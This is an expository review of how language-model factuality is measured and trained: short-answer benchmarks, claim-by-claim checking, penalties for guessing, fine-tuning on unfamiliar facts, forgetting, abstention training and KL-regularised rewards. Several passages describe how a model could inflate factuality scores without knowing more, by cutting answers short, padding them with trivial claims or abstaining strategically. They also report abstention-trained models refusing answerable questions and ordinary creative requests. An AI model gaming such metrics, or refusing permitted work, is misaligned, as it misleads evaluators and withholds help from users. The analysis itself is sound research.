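*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a short-answer test of 1,000 questions selected from an earlier OpenAI benchmark. Each question has one definite answer, such as the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, and models must answer without a search tool. A second language model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A hedged reply that settles on a wrong answer counts as incorrect. A reply that lists several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted, since otherwise a model could raise its score by naming every plausible answer.

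If a model gives c correct answers, i incorrect ones and a abstentions, the total is N = c + i + a, and the basic measures are:

accuracy = c / N

accuracy on attempted questions = c / (c + i)

error rate over all questions = i / N

error rate over attempted questions = i / (c + i)

The error rate over all questions can be far lower than the error rate over attempted questions. Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and answered 19.2% of all questions correctly, so it was wrong on 16.3% of all questions but on 45.9% of those it attempted. GPT-4o attempted 97.0% and answered 34.4% correctly, so its error rates were 62.6% and 64.5%. Claude Opus 4 made about a quarter as many errors as GPT-4o, but it also gave just over half as many correct answers.

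Haas and colleagues rank models by F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. This simplifies to

F1 = 2c / (2c + 2i + a)

so an incorrect answer adds twice as much to the denominator as an abstention. Replacing an abstention with a guess adds 1 to the denominator, and a correct guess also adds 2 to the numerator. Guessing therefore raises F1 whenever the chance of being right is more than half the model's current F1. The top model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 of 55.6%, so it would have gained from any guess with a better than 28% chance of being right.

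Error rates on such tests differ from those that ordinary users experience. Haas and colleagues favoured questions that three leading models had all answered incorrectly, to keep the test difficult. They also removed near-duplicates, because the original benchmark had 119 questions on the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. A model could have raised its score by almost three percentage points by improving on this subject alone.

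### Checking long answers claim by claim

A biography or an explanation can contain dozens of facts, some true and some false, so a single mark for the whole text is too crude. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a procedure that later tests have adapted:

1. Ask the model for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages, and set aside any refusals.
2. Split each biography into short claims that each contain one piece of information.
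3. Discard claims that are irrelevant to the person, and check the rest against Wikipedia.
4. Calculate the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, and average it over the biographies.

If a text contains A claims and the source supports S of them, its claim precision is P = S / A. Min and colleagues measured this for generated biographies in 2023, and ChatGPT scored 58.3% while the search-based system PerplexityAI scored 71.5%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automated version, whose estimates differed from the human scores by less than 2%.

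An unsupported claim is not always false. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI and found that 13 contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Seven others were missing from pages that would probably have mentioned them if they were true, five were matters of opinion, and three had been mislabeled by the annotators. A model may therefore lose points for stating something it learned from a source outside Wikipedia.

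Biographies consist mostly of checkable facts, but many texts also contain advice, opinions or hypothetical examples. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only verifiable claims and uses a search engine to look for evidence. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version of this method, defines a verifiable claim as a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. Song and colleagues found that a model's score on one task, such as writing biographies, did not necessarily predict its score on another.

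VeriScore also measures detail. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets K to the median number of supported claims across all the models' responses in a subject area. A response with S supported claims has recall R = min(S/K, 1), and its final score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision. Suppose K is 20 and a model makes 30 claims, of which 18 are supported. Its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.72. After training, it makes only ten claims, of which nine are supported. Precision rises to 0.90, but recall falls to 0.45 and F1 to 0.60. Precision alone would show a large improvement, although the user now gets half as many supported claims.

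This form of recall depends on which models are compared, and it counts correct claims whether or not a good answer needs them. For questions about images, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a list of essential facts that people wrote in advance for each question. A response passes only if it covers those facts and contradicts nothing. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar overall scores (44.1% and 46.1%), but GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often (64.7% against 57.3%) and covered the essential facts less often (59.9% against 68.4%).

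### Better scores without better knowledge

The easiest way to raise claim precision is to end the text early. In all three systems that Min and colleagues studied, claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning. The researchers suggest that this happens because facts such as nationality and profession come first and are common in training data, and because early mistakes lead to later ones. Cutting off the second half of each biography would therefore raise the score without changing the model.

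A model can also replace specific claims with ones that are easy to get right. It can write that the festival with two reported founding dates "began in the early twentieth century", which is true whether the year is 1901 or 1910. It can add that the festival "takes place in a town" and "attracts visitors". Claim precision gives each of these statements as much weight as the exact year. Recall based on K does not solve this, because a model can still reach the expected number of claims by adding trivial ones.

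Abstention can have an even larger effect. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests whether models can describe people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a matching description 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%. *KGHaluBench* treats the two models as equally knowledgeable, but Llama may know more, since it might have correctly described some of the entities it declined.

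FActScore excludes refusals from its average, as Min and colleagues acknowledge, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people. Precision fell steeply for rarer subjects, from 80% to 16% for ChatGPT. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), an encyclopedia of about 1.3 million articles that three families of models wrote from memory, suggests that a precision score can miss a model's main failure. An audit of a sample of its claims found that the models failed mainly by leaving facts out, and less by getting them wrong.

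The checker can also share the model's errors. If a checker searches for the festival and finds that most pages give the false year, 1901, it will probably mark that year as supported. Training that made the model repeat 1901 more consistently would then appear to make it more factual. A checker that relies on its own parametric knowledge could make the same mistake if it learned from similar data.

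Automated judges are useful but make mistakes. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) tested models on details of its author's life and found that the best judges detected known errors with an F1 of 0.93. In the image test, however, human annotators rejected more than a third of the contradictions that the automated judge reported. Cheng and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge for their test of factual recall. To check whether this affected the results, they compared it with a panel of Gemini, OpenAI and xAI models, which ranked the systems in the same order. This is evidence against favouritism, but it cannot rule out errors that all the judges share.

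Even a sensible revision of the grading rules can change the error rate. Under the older SimpleQA grading instructions, 8,333 was a wrong answer for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 because the reference answer was 8,282. Haas and colleagues now accept any number from 8,199 to 8,365. Before-and-after comparisons therefore need the same grader as well as the same questions.

### Penalising wrong answers

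Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule from the festival example, a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, or 3 points when t is 0.75. Suppose two models take the same test of 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Error rate over all questions | 40% | 10% |
| Error rate over attempted questions | 40% | 16.7% |
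| F1 | 60% | 62.5% |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 60 − 120 = −60 | 50 − 30 = 20 |

Model A is more accurate, but Model B does better on every other measure. The two would tie if the penalty for a mistake were one third of a point (t = 0.25). A is the better choice for a user who would penalize mistakes less than that.

The table does not show which model has more knowledge. Model B might be Model A with a rule for abstaining, in which case it still has all of A's knowledge. Of the 40 questions it declines, it would have answered ten correctly and 30 incorrectly. Declining them was the right decision, because answering them would have lowered its score by 80 points. But B might instead have lost those ten facts, so that it would get only 50 answers right even if it had to answer every question. Its score would be 20 in both cases.

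Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two models on SimpleQA in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and o4-mini 20.6%. But GPT-5-mini was wrong on only 20.8%, compared with 76.8% for o4-mini, because it declined to answer 63.2%. The researchers then told both models to guess when unsure, because only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the first test had come from withholding answers. Most of those answers would have been wrong, since its error rate rose to 76.7% when it guessed.

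### Do benchmarks reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists after post-training partly because of how most benchmarks are scored. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, network designs and training methods, so these choices will tend to favour models that guess.

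"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, which grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" may get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with some hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. The paper argues that more hallucination tests would do little while the main benchmarks continue to reward guessing, and it proposes adding its scoring rule to those benchmarks instead.

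In a test of one simple way to reduce hallucination, four models answered each question twice and abstained if they judged their two answers inconsistent. The method lowered every model's accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. But when a point was deducted for each mistake, the method raised every model's score, and GPT-5's average rose from 0.05 to 0.28 points per question. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method, even though it made all four models more reliable.

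When the prompt then included the scoring rule, the double-answer method improved scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, the method had the model choose the better of its two answers and never abstain. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) largely agrees but limits the argument. On multiple-choice questions, guessing is better than abstaining even for a model that knows nothing. On open questions, guessing helps only if the model has some information about the answer, since a random date or name will almost never be right. The paper also argues that changing a benchmark's scoring affects the training signal itself only when the benchmark is also used as training data.

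The argument identifies an incentive but does not measure how strongly developers respond to it. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of SimpleQA even though this lowered its accuracy, so developers clearly care about more than accuracy. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely say how serious a mistake would be, so a model that abstains well when a prompt states the penalty might still misjudge how serious a mistake would be in an ordinary request.

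### Scores in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) responded to this problem with a benchmark that penalises guessing. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The benchmark's 6,000 questions cover subjects such as law, health and software, and the prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. One question, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given".

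The main score is 100 × (c − i) / N, where c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect answers and N the number of questions. A wrong answer therefore subtracts as much as a correct answer adds, and partly correct answers count as zero. The best model at launch, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36.

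Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", which they define as i / (N − c), or incorrect answers as a share of all the questions a model did not get right. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and the other ten incorrectly has a hallucination rate of 100%, even though it is wrong only a tenth of the time. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from later in 2026, a model with only about a billion weights had the lowest rate, 1%. A rate that low means the model hardly ever gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one, but it does not show how much the model knew.

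Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so its score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined or partly answered only about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its 11% hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and about 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered over a third.

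These two models resemble A and B in the example. If the same answers were scored with a penalty of 3, Gemini 4 Carbon would get about 45 points and Fable 5.1 about 2, but with no penalty Fable 5.1 would score higher. The scores don't show whether Gemini 4 Carbon can answer fewer questions correctly or declines more of the questions it could answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, 4%, but it is not in the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

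The best models have improved greatly since 2025, mainly by giving more correct answers. On the original questions, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy in 2025, at 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Fable 5.1 later reached 67% accuracy and a score of 43, which implies a hallucination rate of about 73%. It made fewer mistakes in total because it knew more, but when it lacked the right answer it still usually gave a wrong one. Artificial Analysis reported that earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but scored 20, compared with 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

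The FACTS suite still uses accuracy as its headline measure. Its test of factual recall is relevant to content fidelity because Wikipedia contains every answer, so the models had probably seen the facts in training. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led this test with 76.4%. OpenAI's o3 had slightly higher accuracy than the newer GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%), but GPT-5 abstained more often and was more accurate on the questions it attempted (64.3% against 58.2%).

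### Measuring a change in fidelity

To judge how a factuality method affects fidelity, researchers need to measure several things before and after applying it.

| Measurement | Procedure | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims retained | List the claims that the original model gets right, and count how many the changed model still gets right | Lost facts, even if new ones keep the total the same |
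| Accuracy when forced to answer | Tell both models that mistakes cost nothing and that they must always guess | Knowledge that abstention conceals |
| Confidence calibration | Compare how sure each model is with how often it is right | Whether the model can tell which answers to withhold |
| Output diversity | Ask each question many times and compare the meanings of the answers | Alternatives that the model no longer gives |

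Measuring retention requires tracking individual facts, because overall accuracy can stay the same while a model loses some facts and gains others. If a model answers 60 questions correctly before training and 60 afterwards, it may have lost ten facts and gained ten others, keeping only 83% of the original 60. Confidence calibration needs to be reported with the other measurements, because a model that is always wrong and always reports zero confidence is perfectly calibrated.

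A model that answers wrongly when forced to guess may still have the fact in its weights. The test by Calderon and colleagues distinguishes whether a model has encoded a fact from whether it can recall it. The test also uses text completions, which suit base models because these may fail a direct question only because they have not learned to respond to instructions. It generates its questions automatically, so researchers could apply it to other parts of a training corpus.

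To find the cause of a change, researchers can also compare the model with one that had similar post-training without the factuality method, which shows which effects come from post-training in general. If the system uses retrieval, they also need to test it without the documents. Haas and colleagues found that models with search tools answered SimpleQA Verified almost perfectly, so a score obtained with search is weak evidence of what remains in the weights.

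## What happens when fine-tuning teaches a model facts it did not know?

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model less accurate even if every training example is true. Suppose the pretraining data contained nothing about a local festival, and developers fine-tune the model on the question "In what year did the festival begin?" with the correct answer, 1910. The model may store this fact, but it may also become more willing to name a year for any festival it knows nothing about. And because storing a fact changes weights that hold other facts, the model may start to miss questions it used to answer correctly.

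### Known and unknown examples

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that later work builds on, described in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, short questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

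| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Likeliest answer always correct | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Likeliest answer sometimes correct | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Likeliest answer never correct, but some samples are | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | 36% |

They built fine-tuning sets of equal size, with the share of Unknown examples ranging from none to all, and trained the model for up to 50 passes through the data. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

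The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the Known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes, when the model had learned most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown ones, and then declined. A straight line described the pattern well:

test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Here K and U are the shares of the whole training set made up of Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far. When half the training examples were Unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. When all of them were Unknown, accuracy on HighlyKnown questions, which test facts the model had known well, fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

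Fifty passes is more than most developers would use, and Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), training Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they trained the model only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. The larger models, with seven and eight billion weights, showed the same trends.

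### How a model learns facts about people

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked how a model with only 44 million weights learned facts from the start of training. They trained it on biographies of invented people, each with six details such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. For each person, they tested the model on sentences it had not seen about that person, so repeating a memorised sentence would not help.

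The model learned in three phases. It first learned how common each birthplace or employer was in the whole population. Its performance then plateaued at the level achievable from those frequencies alone. Finally, it began to connect people with their own details. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the network was forming attention patterns that let it use a person's name to find the answer. When a new model started with the finished patterns, the plateau disappeared.

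On the plateau, the model spread its probability over the possible answers at the frequencies in its data. As it learned about individuals, it also began to hallucinate, giving confident wrong answers about people it had never seen. Its content fidelity rose for people in its data, while its probabilities for unseen people moved away from the population's frequencies. It was still less confident about unseen people than about those in its data, which leaves some basis for teaching it to abstain.

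Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on new people. Within a few hundred steps, it lost much of its knowledge of the original people, before it had learned much about the new ones. The loss was worse when there were more new people. Further training on some of the original people did not cause this loss. The attention patterns changed very little, so the researchers attribute the loss to changes in the layers that store facts.

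### Guessing or interference

The two main explanations for these errors are that fine-tuning teaches a model to guess and that new facts interfere with similar facts it already holds. Gekhman and colleagues favoured the first, because learning Unknown examples also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of question absent from the training set. For example, training on the locations of obscure places could encourage wrong answers about who founded a company.

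Kaplan and colleagues tested the explanations against each other by teaching a model which country each of many invented places is in. Some places had names that recombined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on either kind rewards the model for answering about something it does not know, so if a general habit of guessing caused the harm, both should do similar damage. But training on a million new facts with realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while training with identifiers never lowered it by more than 4. Partly realistic names had effects in between.

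They explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each subject has a vector and the network scores answers by comparing it with stored associations. After a small training step on a new fact, the score of an answer to an old question changes by

change in score = (push towards or away from that answer) × (overlap between the two subjects' vectors)

When a model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it also becomes more likely to place Milan in Greece, because it represents both as cities. Learning that an identifier is in Greece hardly affects where the model places Milan, because the identifier's representation has little overlap with Milan's.

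This is strong evidence that interference causes much of the forgetting, but it does not rule out that fine-tuning also encourages guessing. Kaplan and colleagues measured errors on facts the model had known, but a habit of guessing would do the most harm on questions it could never answer. A model might also learn to guess about random identifiers without doing so for ordinary names.

The effect of new facts also depends on whether known facts of the same kind are mixed in with them. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on the birth years, death years, universities and fields of study of invented people. When every example of one kind, such as universities, was new to the model, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. It fell much less if some examples of that kind were already known.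 The models that made more errors paid less attention to the person's name and relied more on the surrounding words. Adding a small amount of known material late in training restored this attention and greatly reduced the errors.

### Are the old facts erased?

A model can still hold a fact that it gets wrong after fine-tuning. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, pretrained a model on 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the first token of the old answers fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then retrained the model for a single pass on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. It got almost all of the complete answers right, and still got 96% right when the retraining came after the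 full course of fine-tuning. The retraining contained none of the tested facts, so the weights must still have held them.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that a model can sometimes recover old facts without retraining on old material. They taught a small model new facts whose answers all came from one part of the vocabulary. Its accuracy on old facts with answers outside that part collapsed, partly recovered as it learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

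The collapse came from a change common to all the old facts. Early in fine-tuning, the model improves most easily by favouring the part of the vocabulary that contains the new answers. This shifts its internal representations of all subjects in the same direction, so the new answers score higher than the old ones, although the differences between the old facts survive. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift hinders it, and further training partly reverses the shift. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared change from the scores of the old answers, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. That decline came from separate changes to each fact, which accumulated and did lasting damage.

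They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with a billion weights. It recovered old facts after learning random details about invented people, but not after learning the manufacturers of real products. A product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the common shift stayed useful and training never reversed it. In both cases, removing one direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, though the model then recalled fewer of the new ones. Both erasure and loss of access therefore occur in this model, but how much each contributes in a large commercial model is unknown.

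A change in style can also resemble a loss of knowledge. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three small chat models on 9,600 short answers containing new facts. On an instruction-following test, the median response shrank from 190 words to 20 and accuracy fell by 45 points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy changed by only 0.4 points on average. Much of the damage was clearly in how the models answered, though the MMLU result does not prove that they kept all their knowledge, because choosing an option is easier than recalling a fact unaided.

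### Filtering out unknown facts

The simplest remedy is to remove examples that the base model does not know. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, this prevented most of the late decline in accuracy and barely reduced accuracy at the best stopping point. However, keeping only the best-known facts gave worse results. A model trained on HighlyKnown examples reached 40.5% accuracy, while one trained on MaybeKnown examples reached 43.6%, because the second model became better at answering questions it was less sure about.

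Long answers are harder to filter because they mix known and unknown claims. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared several methods using 3,468 training conversations and Qwen 3 4B, a base model with four billion weights. They asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Answers used for fine-tuning | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
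|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Original answers without low-probability claims | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Original answers without claims the model cannot recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| Base model's own answers | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Base model's own answers without unsupported claims | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |

Removing claims that the base model gave a low probability made the answers more accurate and kept nearly all of the supported claims. The stricter recall method asked the base model several questions about each claim, removed the claim if the answers were inconsistent, and replaced the whole answer with a refusal if too little remained. This cut the number of unsupported claims from about 9,000 to 2,000 but also halved the number of supported ones. Becker and colleagues found that almost all the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary model hallucinated.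 Some of the missing claims may still be stored in the model.

A further test kept the number of answers and refusals in the training set fixed and changed only the proportion of known claims in the answers. When none of the claims were known, the model refused 4 of the 500 biographies and 39.1% of its claims were supported. When half were known, the results hardly changed (13 refusals and 39.5%). When all were known, it refused 214 and 51.8% of its claims were supported. A likely explanation is that a model can learn when to refuse only if the training answers contain only known claims. This test covered one small model, and the training answers with only unknown claims were somewhat shorter.

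### The model's own outputs and replay

Training a model on its own answers should avoid teaching it unfamiliar facts, but it also trains the model on its own mistakes. In the comparison by Becker and colleagues, this method reduced hallucination only when they first removed unsupported claims from the answers.

Self-distillation uses the model's own probabilities instead of its text. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and then added a KL penalty for moving away from that copy while the model learned new facts. Accuracy on known facts fell by 2 points instead of about 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts as under standard fine-tuning. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, accuracy on known facts fell 1.7 points from its peak, compared with 7.4 under standard fine-tuning, with no loss in answer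 quality. If developers do not need the new facts, they can instead train only the attention layers. In the main experiment, this taught the model to answer in the right format while it learned 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on the known ones.

Replay mixes old material into the new training data. It works less well for isolated facts than for general skills, because training on one fact does little to preserve another. In *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) trained models with seven and eight billion weights first on a set of facts and then on other data. Replaying 10% of the old facts raised accuracy on the whole set from 40.1% to 83.9% when the later data was code, mathematics or chat, but left it at 60% or lower when the later data was more facts. For random strings, the hardest material, mixing random words into the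 first stage and general text into the second worked better than replay (53.2%, compared with 41.6%). *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that 10% replay preserved a substantial amount of pretraining knowledge, and preserved more when it covered a wider range of facts.

Developers who lack the original data can generate a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had models produce text without a prompt and penalised any change in their predictions on that text. This nearly eliminated forgetting, as did replaying real pretraining text. The method worked only if the model had spare capacity. A model with six million weights that had already trained on 100 billion tokens could not learn more Spanish without getting worse at English. For chat models, Shi and colleagues replayed the model's own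 answers to general instructions. This cut the average drop in score on five tests of general skills from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models still learned the new facts. The tests do not show whether each old fact survived, or whether replay affects how often a model declines to answer.

### Training a model to admit ignorance

Developers can also keep the unknown questions and change the answers to "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues did this with a training set that was half Unknown. At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, and correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%. Accuracy on the questions it answered did not decline with longer training. Reinforcement learning can also teach abstention by rewarding it directly.

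Unnecessary refusals can be a much bigger problem. Becker and colleagues tested their models on real questions mixed with versions in which an invented term replaced a noun. The model trained with the recall method refused 79% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 51% for the ordinary model. But judging from its scores, it also refused about 47% of the answerable ones, up from 24%. On a separate instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing that it had little reason to decline.

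A model can also give its answer and then mark it as doubtful. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) tested this on Llama 3.2-3B. The method samples five answers per fact to estimate how well the model knows it, gives well-known examples more weight in training, and adds an "I don't know" marker after the correct answer if all five samples were wrong. On a set of general questions, the trained model marked 11% of its correct answers as doubtful, compared with 50% for R-Tuning, an earlier method that divides examples into known and unknown. On medical questions, the shares were 22% and 75%. However, the published figures imply that the new method also marked fewer of the wrong answers on the general questions, about 56% compared with about 90% for R-Tuning. Overall accuracy was within two points of ordinary fine-tuning on all three question sets. Because the marker comes after the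 answer, users can still see the answer, and developers can switch the marker off.

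## What does a reward for factual accuracy do to a model's answers?

A reward for factual accuracy grades answers that the model wrote itself, whereas fine-tuning on prepared text trains it on answers that developers chose, and may teach it to state things that have no basis in what it has learned. The reward can make a model much more accurate without teaching it any new facts, mainly by changing which of its possible answers it gives. It can also suppress true answers if the grader has no evidence for them.

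### From ranked answers to rewards

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) introduced a method now known as FactTune, which needs no human graders. A program ranks a model's answers by accuracy, using either retrieved text or a model's own confidence. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model on these rankings. On topics outside the training set, a larger share of Llama-2's claims were correct after this training than after ordinary RLHF.

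DPO minimises the following loss:

−log σ( β log [π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)] − β log [π(y₋) / π₀(y₋)] )

Here y₊ is the better answer and y₋ is the worse one, π₀ gives their probabilities before training, and π gives their current probabilities. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

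*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary post-training often made models state more falsehoods, partly because it trained them on unfamiliar text. Accounting for factuality in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO made answers more factual, and the models still followed instructions well. But DPO ranks whole answers, so it can reinforce a false sentence in the better answer. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by training only on the correct sentences of the better answer and the incorrect sentences of the worse one.

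These methods rank a fixed set of answers, and the model's own writing soon stops resembling them. In reinforcement learning, a checker grades new answers from the model throughout training. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. Suppose two of eight answers earn 1 and the other six earn 0. GRPO subtracts the average, 0.25, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the two successful answers a score of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Training then makes the successful answers more probable and the others less probable. If all eight earn the same reward, the prompt has no effect apart from the KL penalty.

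### The ideal solution

With a KL penalty, reinforcement learning tries to maximise

average reward − β × Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the old one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. For a fixed prompt, we set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one. This gives

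log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + constant

where r(y) is the reward for answer y. The new probability is therefore proportional to the old probability times exp(r(y)/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with the old model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose β is 0.5 and every answer that is not false earns a reward of 1. The reward then multiplies the weight of these answers by exp(2), or about 7.39.

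| Answer | Old probability | Reward | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer A | 0.3 | 1 | 2.22 | 0.53 |
| True answer B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Abstention | 0.1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| False answers | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

A is still three times as likely as B, because both receive the same reward. As β approaches zero, the probability of a false answer also approaches zero, and the probabilities of the other answers approach 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this limit the filtered model, since it removes invalid answers but keeps the original ranking of the valid ones.

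A graded reward also changes the proportions among true answers. If A earns 0.9 and B earns 0.5, their ratio becomes 3 × exp(0.4/0.5), or about 6.7 to 1, with β at 0.5, and about 164 to 1 with β at 0.1. B might score lower only because fewer web pages mention it or because it contains less detail.

Even the ideal solution may be unfaithful to the training data. It preserves the proportions the model had before reinforcement learning, but other post-training has usually come first and may already have moved the model away from the data. The false answers may also reflect the data, as with the festival's false founding year. In that case, reinforcement learning moves the model in the example a total variation distance of 0.38 from its data.

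### Why training departs from it

Actual training approaches the solution in many small steps, which can favour answers that were already common. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this for a simple model that chooses among a fixed set of answers without a KL penalty. If p is an answer's probability and a is its reward minus the current average, the logarithm of the ratio between A and B changes at the rate

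p(A) × a(A) − p(B) × a(B)

In the example, the average reward starts at 0.5, so a is 0.5 for both true answers. The rate is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, so A becomes more likely relative to B even though they earn the same reward. If we treat the false answers as a single outcome and follow the equation forward, A is about 5.9 times as likely as B when the probability of a false answer has fallen to 0.12, and about 18 times as likely when it has fallen to 0.01.

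A KL penalty counteracts this drift, but developers have to tune its strength. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the answer's probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. This worked well in their tests on artificial puzzles and molecule design. But for a factual question, it would push A, B and abstention towards a third each, which would still erase the three-to-one ratio.

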